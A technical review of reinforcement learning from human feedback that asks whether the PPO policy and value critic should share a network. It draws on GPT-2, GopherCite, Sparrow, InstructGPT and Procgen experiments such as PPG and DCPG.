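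A pretrained language model already has many of these features. Ziegler and colleagues cite work by Radford and colleagues in which generatively trained models learned to classify sentiment from very few labelled examples. If the hidden state already encodes sentiment, a value head can predict a sentiment reward without changing the backbone, and the value gradient does little to help the policy. If the reward depends on something the hidden state lacks, the gradient can help more, but it also has to change the shared layers more. Pretraining thus strengthens the case for letting the critic read the policy's hidden state but weakens the case for letting the value loss train the shared layers.

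### GPT-2 with a value head

Ziegler and colleagues trained GPT-2 to summarize articles and to continue passages from books in a positive or a vividly descriptive style. They used 5,000 human comparisons for each style. Labelers preferred the trained model's continuations to the original model's 88% of the time for the positive style and 86% for the descriptive one. In the style tasks, the prompt had up to 64 tokens and the continuation 24.

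Hugging Face's reproduction of the code shows that the critic was a value head on the policy, which produced a number at each of the 88 positions of prompt and continuation. The reward model also produced a number at each position, but the program kept only the last one. On the style tasks, the reproduction's learning curves closely matched the original's. On summarization, Hugging Face found training brittle, and although the reward rose, the model did not develop the copying behaviour that Ziegler and colleagues had described. That attempt does not show whether the critic was the cause. The style results show that a shared network is good enough for short continuations, but not whether a separate critic would have done better.

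OpenAI's code initialized the reward head with random weights of typical size $1/\sqrt{d+1}$, where $d$ is the length of the hidden state, so the head's weight vector had a norm of about 1. It initialized the value head's weights and bias to zero.

If the value head's weights start at zero, only the policy loss contributes to the first update to the backbone. The value head also learns in that update, so its weights are no longer zero from the second update on.

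A small example shows how quickly this happens. Suppose the hidden state is fixed at $h = (1, 2)$, the target is 1, and plain gradient descent trains the head with a learning rate of 0.1.

| Update | Head's weights before the update | Prediction | Error | Norm of the value gradient entering the backbone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 0) | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| 2 | (0.1, 0.2) | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.11 |
| 3 | (0.15, 0.3) | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0.08 |
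| 4 | (0.175, 0.35) | 0.875 | −0.125 | 0.05 |

The value gradient entering the backbone is a product of the value head's error and its weights. It is zero while the weights are zero, peaks when the head is halfway to its target, and then shrinks with the error. In a real run the error never disappears, because answers with the same beginning get different scores and the policy keeps changing. Once the head's weights have grown, the backbone therefore keeps receiving a value gradient until the run ends.

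Ziegler and colleagues made four updates on each batch, so the head was at zero, and the protection complete, only for the first update on the first batch. A rough estimate from their settings suggests that the head may not have stayed small for long. In the style tasks the initial learning rate was $1.41 \times 10^{-5}$, and early in training Adam moves each weight by about the learning rate. If the numbers in the hidden state have a typical size of 1, then 1,280 weights can change the prediction by 0.018 per update if their effects add up, and about 55 updates could take it from 0 to 1. Two million answers in batches of 1,024, with four updates per batch, make about 7,800 updates, so the protection could be largely gone within the first 1% of the run.

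Starting the value predictions at 0 has another advantage, though it lasts no longer than the first. The policy began as the pretrained model, whose answers had a mean score of 0 after reward normalization, so predicting 0 was roughly right on average at the start of training.

Random weights can give a much worse start. TRL still includes a class that puts a value head on a language model. Hugging Face's documentation gives random initialization as the default and also offers a normal distribution with a range of 0.2. If that range is the standard deviation and the hidden state again has 1,280 numbers of typical size 1, both the head's norm and its first predictions are around 7. With returns that vary by about 1, the errors are also around 7, so the gradient entering the backbone from a single token has a norm of about 50. A developer who uses this class can avoid this by setting the head's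 weights to zero before training.

### DeepMind's shared critics

DeepMind used a shared critic on a much larger model in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022). The researchers trained a policy of 280 billion parameters with advantage actor-critic (A2C), an older method than PPO that also weights tokens by advantages but does not clip probability ratios. To save memory, they shared parameters between the policy and the value function and froze the first 64 of the 80 transformer layers at their pretrained values.

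Their value head was larger than GPT-2's. It had two hidden layers of 2,048 units and predicted the final reward, without discounting, from the backbone's final hidden state at each token. For a hidden state of 8,192 numbers, such a head has about 21 million weights, which is over 2,000 times as many as a linear head but only 0.03% of a 70-billion-parameter model. The extra layers let it fit curved relationships like the one between a score lead and a probability.

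In *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (2022), Menick, Trebacz and colleagues used the same training setup for GopherCite, a model that answers questions and supports each answer with a quotation. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022) describes DeepMind's dialogue agent Sparrow, whose policy had 70 billion parameters. The policy again had 64 of 80 layers frozen, parameters shared with the value function, and a value head with two hidden layers of 2,048 units.

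Freezing the bottom 64 layers prevents either loss from changing them, so the critic can use their features at no risk to the policy. The policy and value gradients can interfere only in the top 16 layers, where they still add up. The backward pass also has to go through only those 16 layers, so by the earlier count an update takes about 1.4 units instead of 3. However, neither the policy nor the critic can adapt the features in the bottom four fifths of the network.

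Perez and colleagues also dealt with the scale of the value loss by using PopArt, which keeps running estimates of the mean and spread of the critic's targets and trains the value head on normalized targets. Whenever the estimates change, PopArt rescales the head's last layer to keep its predictions in the original units the same. In a shared network, this keeps a change in reward scale from multiplying the critic's gradient on the backbone. They set PopArt's step size to $10^{-4}$, which makes the estimates move slowly, so a sudden change in the rewards would still affect that gradient for a while. They also clipped the gradient norm at 1, so a large critic error could still shrink the policy's contribution to an update.

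GopherCite's results show that reinforcement learning with this kind of critic can improve a large model. Menick and colleagues asked human raters whether answers were plausible and supported by their quotations. On a filtered subset of Natural Questions, which has questions with short factual answers, the share of answers that met both criteria rose from 50.4% for the supervised model to 60.9% after reinforcement learning. On a set that calls for longer explanations, it rose from 36.4% to 46.3%. Each figure has a margin of error of 6 to 8 points.

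On the factual questions, choosing the best of 64 answers by reward-model score raised the supervised model to 80.0% and the model trained with reinforcement learning to 74.8%, a difference within the margin of error. All of these comparisons measure the whole training method and none varies the critic, so we can't tell from them whether a separate value network would have produced a larger gain, a smaller one or the same.

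### Published coefficients

A value-loss coefficient is hard to interpret without knowing the form of the loss it multiplies and the network it acts on. The third column of the table converts the published coefficient to $c$, the coefficient when the value loss is defined as half the squared error.

| Source | Published coefficient | Equivalent $c$ | Architecture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schulman and colleagues, PPO on Atari games (2017) | 1 | 2 | the network from A3C, an earlier actor-critic method |
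| PyTorch, default in torchtune | 0.1 | 0.1 | the loss function accepts predictions from a value head or a separate critic |
| Hugging Face, default in TRL's current trainer | 0.1 | not documented | separate critic |
| Fallah and colleagues, PPO on Qwen3-8B (2026) | none listed | unknown | value head on the policy's base model |

The value-loss coefficient used for Atari is nominally 10 times torchtune's, and 20 times when both are expressed in the same convention. PPO still learned well with it. PPO had the highest average reward over all of training in 30 of 49 games, compared with 18 for ACER, a more complicated actor-critic method, and 1 for A2C.

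A coefficient of 2 would have made the policy worse in the previous section's hypothetical batch, where the value gradient was five times as large as the policy gradient and partly opposed to it. On Atari, the two gradients must usually have been less opposed, or the value gradient smaller. Either way, a coefficient that suits a small network trained from random weights on game scores can't be used to choose one for a pretrained language model with its own reward scale.

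Developers also carry coefficients over from one program to another. Ziegler and colleagues took their PPO program from OpenAI Baselines, a collection of reinforcement-learning code, and kept its defaults for any settings they do not list. PyTorch's *PPOLoss*, the documentation for torchtune's loss function, lists Baselines and the code for Hugging Face's GPT-2 reproduction as references. Developers who accept torchtune's default of 0.1 are therefore using a loss modelled in part on code for a value head on GPT-2, whatever critic they use.

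TRL kept `vf_coef` after it dropped the shared design. Its current trainer uses a separate critic, so there is no common backbone in which the coefficient could balance the policy and value losses. The same is true of the coefficient in NVIDIA's example for NeMo RL.

*Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) also uses a value-loss coefficient with separate networks. The value model starts from the reward model and has its own parameters $\phi$, and the combined loss is $L_\pi(\theta) + \alpha L_V(\phi)$. A value-loss coefficient in a configuration file is therefore not evidence that the policy and the critic share a network.

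### Shared critics in 2026

Developers still use the shared design. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a value head that "often shares the transformer body with the policy" and gives a separate critic as the alternative. This is weak evidence of common practice, especially because the same passage wrongly lists GRPO, which has no critic, as a method that needs a value head.

A more specific example is *CLaaS* (Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, 2026), a system that keeps training a language model while people use it. It trains Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, through a LoRA adapter, a small set of added weights that are trained while the base model stays frozen. For PPO, it adds a critic that shares the base model's backbone and has its own value head. The actor and critic both use a learning rate of $10^{-5}$.

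That rate is typical for fine-tuning a pretrained network but slow for an untrained value head. With 4,096 hidden-state values of typical size 1, Adam could move the prediction by at most about 0.04 per update, so a head that started at zero would need at least 25 updates to reach the maximum reward of 1. A program can raise the head's learning rate without changing the backbone's. Fallah and colleagues also set $\lambda$ to 1, which limits the harm from a poor critic.

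Fallah and colleagues do not specify whether the critic shares the adapter as well as the base model, and the case for sharing depends on it. If the value head uses the backbone's output with the policy's adapter switched on, one pass serves both predictions, and the critic's input reflects the current policy. The value loss can then change the policy through the adapter, unless the program blocks its gradient. If the head uses the frozen base model without the adapter, the value loss cannot change the policy, but the program needs a second pass for the values, and the critic's input comes from the original model rather than the trained one. They did not run a separate critic in either case, so their system shows that the shared design is still in use, but not which of its advantages they obtained.

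## The case for two networks, as in InstructGPT

A year after Ziegler and colleagues trained GPT-2 with a value head, Stiennon and colleagues, an overlapping team at OpenAI, gave the critic its own transformer. They wrote that this keeps value updates from "partially destroying the pretrained policy early in training".

### Why the first updates are the most dangerous

At the first PPO update, the policy is still an exact copy of the supervised model, so it has learned from pretraining and example answers but not yet from the reward. A new critic is least accurate at this point, because its predictions are unrelated to the returns and its errors are about as large as the returns themselves.

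In 2024 Hugging Face published a second reproduction of OpenAI's work, *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, which covers the summarization models. In one example, the supervised model's summary scored −3.4 and the PPO-trained policy's scored 2.9. A value head that starts at 0 would be off by 3.4 on the first summary. By the estimate used earlier for GPT-2, Adam would need about 110 updates to move the predictions that far with a hidden size of 2,048 and a learning rate of $1.5 \times 10^{-5}$, the settings of OpenAI's smaller summarization model.

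These early errors also tend to have the same sign. If the head predicts 0 and nearly every return is around −3, the error is about +3 at every token. The gradient entering the hidden state is then about $3w$ everywhere, so averaging over the batch does not reduce it. Normalized advantages have a mean of 0, so much of the policy gradient cancels across tokens. A coefficient that suits the rest of the run can therefore be too high at the start. Initializing the head at zero delays the problem by only one update.

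The backbone can reduce an error common to all tokens by shifting every hidden state in the same direction. This is easy in GPT-style models because the last operation before the heads adds one learned vector to every hidden state. The policy's output layer takes the same hidden states as input, so the shift also raises the scores of some tokens and lowers those of others at every position. For example, if a word has a 1% probability at each position and the shift raises its score by 1 relative to all the others, its probability rises to 2.7%, and its chance of appearing somewhere in a 48-token summary goes from 38% to 73%.

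The KL penalty discourages such a change, but it acts late. It is zero at the first update, when the policy and the reference model still match, and it reaches the policy through advantages that depend on the same untrained critic. PPO also has little data for repairing the damage. Stiennon and colleagues pretrained their models on 200 to 300 billion tokens. During PPO, the policy wrote 1 million summaries of at most 48 tokens each, or at most 48 million tokens in all, and each summary received one score.

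This is a good argument for keeping the value gradient away from the policy at the start, but that doesn't require a second transformer. A developer could freeze the backbone and train the new value head for the first hundred or so updates. Another option is a *stop-gradient*, where the value head still takes the hidden state as input but its gradient doesn't reach the backbone at any point in the run.

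### The summarization models and the ablation

Stiennon and colleagues trained policies with 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts. The policy, the critic and the reward model were the same size, and the critic started from the reward model's weights. They set $\gamma = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.95$ and made four passes over each batch, which held 512 summaries for the smaller model and 256 for the larger one.

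Labelers preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter policy's summaries to the human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times as large. PPO with separate networks worked, but these comparisons do not include a policy that shared a network with its critic.

That comparison is in an appendix of four sentences and a graph of the reward obtained with each design. Stiennon and colleagues conclude that the results "clearly indicate" an advantage for separate networks over a shared network like that of Ziegler and colleagues. They add that separate networks need more memory and that a separate critic can be initialized from the reward model. The graph's caption refers to separate parameters for the value function and the *reward model*, but the text refers to separate parameters for the value function and the *policy*. The text is probably right, because the earlier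 work used a shared network for the policy and value function.

### What else changed between the two designs

Replacing a value head with a separate critic initialized from the reward model changes three things at once, as the first and last rows of this table show. Comparing the two setups therefore can't isolate which change caused a difference in results.

| Design | Value gradient reaches the policy | Critic has a backbone of its own | Critic starts from the reward model |
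|---|---|---|---|
| Value head on a backbone that both losses train | yes | no | no |
| Value head behind a stop-gradient | no | no | no |
| Separate critic started from the supervised model | no | yes | no |
| Separate critic started from the reward model | no | yes | yes |

Stiennon and colleagues report no results for the two middle rows, so their reported results do not control for the critic's extra capacity or its starting weights. They also do not say how they initialized the separate critic in the ablation, though in the main experiments they initialized it from the reward model.

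With a 1.3-billion-parameter policy, the separate design trains about 2.6 billion parameters. The policy is no bigger, but its layers no longer have to support value prediction, and the critic can learn features that would be useless for choosing tokens. This could raise the reward even if the value gradient does not harm the policy in a shared network. Testing a shared network with a stop-gradient before the value head would help to distinguish the effect of extra capacity from that of interference. If it did as well as the separate design, interference would be the likely cause of the ordinary shared network's lower reward. If it did no better than the ordinary shared network, the critic probably needed layers that its own loss could train.

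Starting from the reward model could also help, since the critic would begin with features that predict the score, but this advantage may not last. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) found that critics started from the supervised model and from the reward model converged to similar results. This makes initialization a less likely explanation for OpenAI's result, but does not rule it out, because the experiments used different models and data.

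A poor choice of value-loss coefficient for the shared network could also account for the whole difference. The appendix reports no sweep of the coefficient, and the paper's list of PPO settings gives no value for it. Stiennon and colleagues say they chose the learning rates through "small amounts of experimentation", but they do not say whether they tuned the shared network separately. A learning rate that works for a policy alone may be too high for a backbone that also receives the value gradient.

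Other researchers can't settle this from the code, because OpenAI released code for running the summarization models but not for training them. Hugging Face had to infer parts of the PPO procedure when it reproduced the work, including how OpenAI scored summaries that never reached an end marker.

Another limit is that the appendix compares the two designs only by reward, which both were trained to maximize, and includes no human ratings. Hugging Face's reproduction shows how far reward and quality can diverge on this task. In two of its runs with a 1-billion-parameter policy, the KL divergence from the supervised model reached about 50 and 85. Those runs earned a higher reward, even after the KL penalty, but GPT-3.5 judged their summaries better than the human-written ones less than 20% of the time. One policy learned to run whole sentences together without spaces. Stiennon and colleagues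 also obtained higher reward-model scores just by lowering the KL coefficient. A fair comparison would therefore match the two designs on KL divergence or ask people to judge the summaries.

A higher reward also doesn't establish that the damage happened early. A jump in KL divergence during the first few dozen updates of the shared run would be evidence of that, as would a sudden loss of accuracy in predicting ordinary text, but the appendix's text mentions neither.

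The ablation is still useful to someone choosing between complete designs. Stiennon and colleagues compared their old design with the new one, and the separate critic, together with the other changes that came with it, earned more reward on the task they cared about. The result is much weaker evidence that value gradients were destroying the policy, or that a shared network with a well-chosen coefficient would have done worse.

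### InstructGPT's critic

InstructGPT kept the separate critic but no longer matched its size to the policy's. The table compares the two setups.

| Setting | Summarization models (2020) | InstructGPT (2022) |
|---|---|---|
| Policy parameters | 1.3 and 6.7 billion | 1.3, 6 and 175 billion |
| Critic parameters | same as the policy | 6 billion for every policy |
| Critic's starting weights | reward model | reward model |
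| Learning rate | one initial rate for PPO: $1.5 \times 10^{-5}$ (1.3 billion), $7 \times 10^{-6}$ (6.7 billion) | critic's own rate: $9 \times 10^{-6}$, or $5 \times 10^{-6}$ with the 175-billion-parameter policy |
| Passes over each batch | 4 | 1 |
| Answers generated | 1 million | 256,000 |

Ouyang and colleagues explain in their appendix why they used 6 billion parameters for the reward model and critic. A reward model with 175 billion could reach a lower validation loss, but its training was less stable, which made it a worse starting point for the critic. A reward model and critic of that size would also have needed far more compute. By the earlier count of passes, they would have roughly doubled the compute for everything except generating the answers and the extra training on pretraining text described below. In preliminary experiments, 6-billion-parameter reward models trained stably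 over a wide range of learning rates and led to equally strong policies. Using the same reward model and critic for every policy size also made it easier to see the effect of the policy's size.

None of these reasons concerns interference. Ouyang and colleagues do not say why the critic is separate from the policy. Their additional experiments vary settings such as the learning rate, KL coefficient and batch size, but do not test a shared critic. It is reasonable to infer that they kept the design because of the 2020 result, since they describe their PPO stage as following that work, and Ouyang, Wu, Lowe and Christiano co-wrote both papers. Their choice of sizes also limited sharing, because a 6-billion-parameter critic cannot be a value head on a policy with 1.3 billion or 175 billion parameters.

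The critic for the largest InstructGPT policy was small and had no access to the policy's hidden state, but labelers still preferred the policy's answers to those of GPT-3 with a few-shot prompt, which contains worked examples, 71% of the time. Good results therefore do not require this access, although a critic with it might have done better still.

Separate networks can use different learning rates, and InstructGPT's settings point to this as an advantage, though Ouyang and colleagues do not mention it. For the 1.3- and 6-billion-parameter policies, they tried learning rates from $2.55 \times 10^{-6}$ to $2.55 \times 10^{-5}$. Without the extra training on pretraining text, every run above $8.05 \times 10^{-6}$ diverged. The critic for the same policies trained at $9 \times 10^{-6}$, a rate at which those policies would have diverged. For the 175-billion-parameter policy, they tried only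 $2.55 \times 10^{-6}$ and $3.74 \times 10^{-6}$, while its critic trained at $5 \times 10^{-6}$. A shared backbone has one learning rate, so either the critic would have had to train more slowly or the policy would have risked diverging.

However, a separate critic did not preserve all of the policy's pretrained abilities. The scores below are for 175-billion-parameter models on SQuAD 2.0, a reading-comprehension test, with a few-shot prompt.

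| Model | F1 score on SQuAD 2.0 |
|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 69.8 |
| Supervised model | 65.9 |
| PPO | 52.0 |
| PPO with pretraining gradients | 69.9 |

PPO scored 14 points below the supervised model, though the comparison is approximate because the PPO runs started from a slightly different supervised model. The policy received no gradients from the value loss, so its own updates were enough to cause the drop. Ouyang and colleagues repaired it by mixing in gradients from next-token prediction on pretraining text, with a weight of 27.8. In tests on the 1.3-billion-parameter model, a KL coefficient 100 times the usual one did not fix such drops.

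These results weaken the case for separation in one way, because they show that destructive updates can come from the policy itself. They also support part of Stiennon and colleagues' reasoning. If the KL penalty cannot undo damage from the policy's own updates, it would be unwise to rely on it for damage from the critic's. A shared critic would also have added a third gradient to a backbone whose training already had to balance two.

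### How the design spread

Open reproductions copied InstructGPT's two-network arrangement along with the rest of its pipeline. Yao, Aminabadi and colleagues (2023) presented DeepSpeed-Chat, a Microsoft system that runs this kind of training from a single script. They aimed to match InstructGPT's three training steps one to one. Their programming interface takes separate actor and critic models and returns a separate loss for each.

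Yao and colleagues give examples that pair policies of 13 and 66 billion parameters with a reward model of 350 million. They describe the PPO stage as updating the weights of the "actor and reward models". The reward model that scores the answers normally stays frozen, so the second model they update is presumably a critic copied from it. If so, the larger policy had nearly 190 times as many parameters as its critic, a much wider gap than InstructGPT's. Training the reward model took 5 minutes of a nine-hour run.

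In July 2023, *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* called starting the critic from the reward model "a common setting". Researchers studying other topics used it too. For example, the experiments in *Extroversion or Introversion?* (2024), on controlling a chatbot's personality, followed InstructGPT and DeepSpeed-Chat. They used Llama 2 Chat 13B as the policy and the reference model, and a version of the same model trained on comparisons as the reward model and the critic.

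Hugging Face's 2024 reproduction followed the summarization paper more closely. It used Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, trained each with four random seeds, and started the critic from the reward model. GPT-3.5 preferred the best 6.9-billion-parameter policy's summaries to the human-written ones nearly 80% of the time, which confirms that the design works outside OpenAI. The PPO ablation that Hugging Face describes concerns reward whitening, so the reproduction provides no evidence on whether separate networks work better than shared ones.

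Hugging Face also sets the value-loss coefficient to 0.1 and Adam's $\epsilon$ to $10^{-5}$, the combination that slowed the critic about threefold in the earlier example. Developers who copy the coefficient but not $\epsilon$ may therefore get a critic that learns at a quite different speed.

Current software still supports a separate critic. NVIDIA's NeMo RL gives the critic its own optimizer, learning rate and gradient-clipping threshold. The example configuration sets the critic's learning rate to $2 \times 10^{-6}$, with a comment that this rate is typically higher than the policy's, as it was for the largest InstructGPT model. Developers can also choose how many passes each network makes over a batch, and they can train the critic alone for some steps before they start training the policy. With a shared backbone, training the shared layers during those steps would also change the policy.

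NVIDIA's example initializes the critic differently from InstructGPT. It trains a model on math problems and checks the answers with a program, so there is no reward model to copy. By default, the critic and the policy start as copies of the same backbone and then train separately.

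## Whether sharing helps or harms: experiments in games and robot control

The summarization ablation could not separate the effect of interference from the effects of the other changes that came with a separate critic. Researchers who train agents for video games and simulated robots can run more thorough tests. Their networks have a few million parameters or fewer, so they can repeat a comparison hundreds of times.

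### Simulated robots

Andrychowicz, Raichuk and colleagues (2020), in *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?*, trained more than 250,000 agents on five simulated robots, from a one-legged hopper to a humanoid. To compare shared and separate networks, they drew 4,000 random configurations for each robot, about half of each type, and trained three agents per configuration. The learning rate, layer sizes, activation function and initialization also varied at random. For shared networks, they drew the weight on the value loss from 0.001, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100.

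The comparison used the 95th percentile of scores, which is roughly what a developer could expect from the best of 20 random configurations. By this measure, separate networks did better on four of the five robots, even though the experiments varied the value-loss coefficient over five orders of magnitude.

However, the method puts sharing at a disadvantage because each coefficient appears in only a fifth of the shared configurations. If only one of the five values worked well, the top 5% of shared configurations would be the top 25% of those with that value, a less selective group than the top 5% of separate configurations. A developer who already knew a good coefficient might see a smaller gap, or none. The sweep also tested no coefficients between 0.001 and 0.1, so it could have missed a good value there.

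Separate networks can also differ in size, which Andrychowicz and colleagues found useful. On HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, the best results came from policies with 16 to 32 units per layer and critics with 256. Wider critics had no apparent drawback on any robot, but a policy that was too wide or too narrow could do much worse. A shared network has to use one width for both, so part of its disadvantage may have come from a poor compromise on size rather than from conflicting gradients.

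### Phasic Policy Gradient

In *Phasic Policy Gradient*, Cobbe, Hilton and colleagues (2020) introduced PPG, a method designed to keep the benefits of sharing without the interference. They tested it on Procgen, a set of 16 video games with program-generated levels, where the agent has to learn everything from the image on the screen.

PPG uses a policy network and a separate critic. The policy network also has its own value head, which PPG uses only to train the policy's features, not to compute advantages. Training alternates between two phases.

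In the *policy phase*, the agent plays, and PPG updates the policy with PPO's clipped objective and an entropy bonus. The separate critic trains on half the squared error between its predictions and the returns. No value gradient reaches the policy network. PPG repeats this for 32 batches of play and stores every observation with its value target.

In the *auxiliary phase*, PPG trains the policy network on all the stored data with the loss

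$$L^{\text{joint}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_t\Big[\big(V_{\theta}(s_t) - V_t^{\text{targ}}\big)^2\Big] + \beta_{\text{clone}}\,\mathbb{E}_t\Big[\text{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{old}}(\cdot \mid s_t),\, \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid s_t)\big)\Big].$$

Here $V_\theta$ is the prediction of the policy network's value head and $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is a copy of the policy saved just before the phase. The first term trains the backbone to learn features that predict returns. The second is a cloning penalty that grows as the new policy's action probabilities move away from the copy's. Cobbe and colleagues set $\beta_{\text{clone}}$ to 1. The separate critic also gets extra training on the stored data during this phase.

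In the earlier example with a hidden state of (1, 2), a step on the value loss alone moved the prediction from 1.2 towards its target of 1.0 but also made token B more likely. The penalty can prevent this side effect. With the head's weights fixed at (0.6, 0.3), the joint loss reaches its minimum of zero at a hidden state of about (0.78, 1.78). The prediction is then exactly 1.0, and both token scores have fallen by 0.22, so the probabilities are unchanged. The value loss can still change the backbone, but the penalty discourages changes that alter the policy's token probabilities.

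Such a solution does not always exist. If the value head's weights were (0.3, −0.3), its prediction would depend only on the difference between the two scores, which also determines the probabilities. Any correction to the value would then change the policy, and the penalty could only limit the change.

The cloning penalty has its own gradient on the policy network and directly opposes the value loss as soon as the probabilities start to change, whereas the KL penalty in RLHF acts only through the advantages.

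The table shows how much data and training each loss gets under the default settings. A step is one action in a game.

| | PPO with a shared network | PPG, policy phase | PPG, auxiliary phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss that trains the policy network | policy loss and value loss | policy loss | value loss and cloning penalty |
| Steps of play in the data | 65,536 | 65,536 | about 2.1 million |
| Passes over the data | 3 | 1 | 6 |
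| Updates to the policy network per 32 batches of play | 768 | 256 | 3,072 |

PPG thus makes 12 auxiliary updates to the policy network for every update on the policy loss. It can do this because the two losses no longer have to use the same data at the same time.

### What the PPG experiments found

PPG learned faster than PPO in nearly every game over 100 million steps. Cobbe and colleagues had tuned the PPO baseline with a sweep that included the relative weight of the value and policy losses, and they describe the chosen weight as near-optimal. They also normalized rewards so that returns had a variance of about 1, which removes much of the coefficient's dependence on reward scale. PPO therefore did not match PPG even with a well-chosen coefficient. This is stronger evidence than the summarization ablation, for which no sweep was reported. But PPG also trains the value function on more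 varied data and for more updates, so its whole advantage can't be attributed to less interference.

Cobbe and colleagues next varied the number of passes for each loss. One pass on the policy loss was best or nearly best in almost every game, while auxiliary training improved results up to about six passes. PPO did best with three passes. They infer that PPO benefits from the second and third only because these give the critic more training. In a shared network trained on one combined loss, raising $c$ makes the value gradient larger but cannot give the critic more passes over each batch than the policy gets.

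Auxiliary phases worked best when they were infrequent. Agents did worse with a phase after every two batches of play than with one after every 32. Cobbe and colleagues conjecture that each phase interferes somewhat with the policy despite the cloning penalty. Frequent phases need not mean more value updates in total, because the number of updates in a phase scales with the amount of stored data in their settings. Another possible explanation is that each phase draws on a smaller and less varied set of observations when phases are frequent, which could by itself produce worse features.

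To test whether the policy needs value gradients at all, Cobbe and colleagues trained ordinary PPO with separate networks on Procgen. It did worse than PPO with a shared network. Raileanu and Fergus (2021), in *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, describe the difference as drastic, with separate networks showing no sign of progress in many of the games. In their explanation, the policy gradient is sparse and noisy, which makes it a poor signal for learning to interpret images, while the value loss gives a denser and less noisy gradient.

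PPG's results also depended more on the policy network's features than on the critic's accuracy. One variant moved the separate critic's extra training from the auxiliary phase to the policy phase, so the auxiliary phase served only to train the policy network's features. This variant did almost as well as the standard version.

Cobbe and colleagues also tested PPG with a single network, which avoids roughly doubling the number of parameters. In the policy phase, a stop-gradient keeps the value loss from changing the shared layers. In the auxiliary phase, the value loss trains the whole network. This version did almost as well as the one with two networks. They had worried that the stop-gradient would make the critic train poorly, but this was not a major problem, probably because the critic could use the full gradient in the auxiliary phase.

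This result suggests that a second network is unnecessary for avoiding interference, at least in Procgen, but it does not show that a permanent stop-gradient would work there. The single-network version succeeded with a temporary stop-gradient, and value gradients could later shape the features. With a permanent stop-gradient, the policy's layers would learn from the policy loss alone, as they do in PPO with separate networks, which did badly.

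### Value prediction and memorized levels

Procgen can also measure how well agents do on levels they have never played. Raileanu and Fergus argue that sharing harms performance on these levels because a critic needs information that a policy should ignore. In their example, from the game Ninja, the agent earns a reward of 10 at the end of the level. Two levels begin with the same situation against different backgrounds, and the best move in both is to go right. An ordinary PPO agent finishes one in 24 steps and the other in 50, so with a discount factor of 0.999, the starting values are about 9.8 and 9.5. The critic can predict these different values only by recognizing the level, for instance from its background colour. If the policy uses the same features, its choices may come to depend on the background too.

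Their method, DAAC, uses separate networks but also trains the policy network to predict advantages. An advantage compares an action with the policy's usual behaviour, so it should depend less than a value does on how much of the level remains. Plain PPO with separate networks lacks this second training signal for the policy network.

After training on 200 levels of each game, DAAC scored 162.3 on new levels and PPG scored 152.2, on a scale where PPO scores 100. On the training levels, PPG scored higher, with 144.5 to DAAC's 131.0. Raileanu and Fergus predicted this pattern, in which value gradients improve performance more on familiar levels than on new ones. In tests on four of the games, replacing DAAC's advantage target with a value target lowered scores on new levels. A shared network with an added advantage head, which also received value gradients, did worse than DAAC too.

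They also trained PPO agents on between 200 and 10,000 levels and found that agents with larger value losses did better on new levels. They take this as a sign that predicting value accurately in a shared network hurts generalization. This is weak evidence, because the number of levels could cause both effects. More levels give the policy more variety to learn from and make returns harder to predict.

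In *Rethinking Value Function Learning for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Moon, Lee and Song (2022) reached a different conclusion about the number of networks. They agreed that critics memorize levels, and measured this with the cosine between the value-loss gradients for pairs of game states. A low cosine means that learning the value of one state barely improves predictions for another, or makes them worse. In PPG's critic, the average cosine fell in most games as they increased the number of training levels to 200.

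Their remedy, delayed-critic policy gradient (DCPG), uses one shared network. In the policy phase, it trains the policy and adds a penalty for any change in the value predictions:

$$C_V = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_t\Big[\big(V_\theta(s_t) - V_{\text{old}}(s_t)\big)^2\Big].$$

In the auxiliary phase, it trains the value predictions on all the stored data and penalizes changes in the policy, as PPG does. Outside this phase, it trains the policy and penalizes changes in the value predictions, so the critic learns nothing from new returns for 32 batches at a time.

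The table gives scores on new levels, scaled so that PPO is 100 in each column. Separate DCPG is a variant of DCPG with an extra critic in its own network. This critic trains as often as PPG's critic and supplies the advantages.

| Method | Critic used for advantages | Extra training signal for the policy's features | Raileanu and Fergus | Moon and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | shared | value loss in every update | 100 | 100 |
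| PPG | separate | value loss in auxiliary phases | 152.2 | 160.3 |
| DAAC | separate | advantage prediction | 162.3 | 136.7 |
| Separate DCPG | separate | value loss in auxiliary phases, with value predictions held steady in between | not tested | 174.4 |
| DCPG | shared | same as for Separate DCPG | not tested | 184.5 |

DCPG's lead over PPG is large compared with the standard deviation between runs, which was 5 to 6 points. A single network with well-timed value updates thus beat a method with two networks, and adding a separate critic to DCPG lowered its score by 10 points. DCPG's critic lagged behind the policy and at first underestimated the returns. Moon and colleagues argue that the lag helped by making it harder to memorize recent states, so it may not always be best for a critic to follow the policy as closely as possible.

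DAAC's scores in the two columns differ by more than 25 points. Moon and colleagues used one setting for all 16 games, but found that reproducing the original result required different settings for different games. DAAC's lead over PPG therefore depended on tuning, and the case for using advantages rather than values as a training signal is weaker than it looked in 2021.

### What separate networks learn

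*Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcin, McInroe and colleagues, 2025) examines the features themselves using *mutual information*, which measures how much knowing one thing reveals about another. The table compares the features of separate PPO networks on Procgen with those of a shared network.

| Information in the features about | Separate policy | Separate critic |
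|---|---|---|
| which training level the agent is in | −20% | +35% |
| the return from the current state | +37% | +41% |
| which action the agent took between two observations | +23% | −48% |
| whether two observations are consecutive | −96% | +324% |

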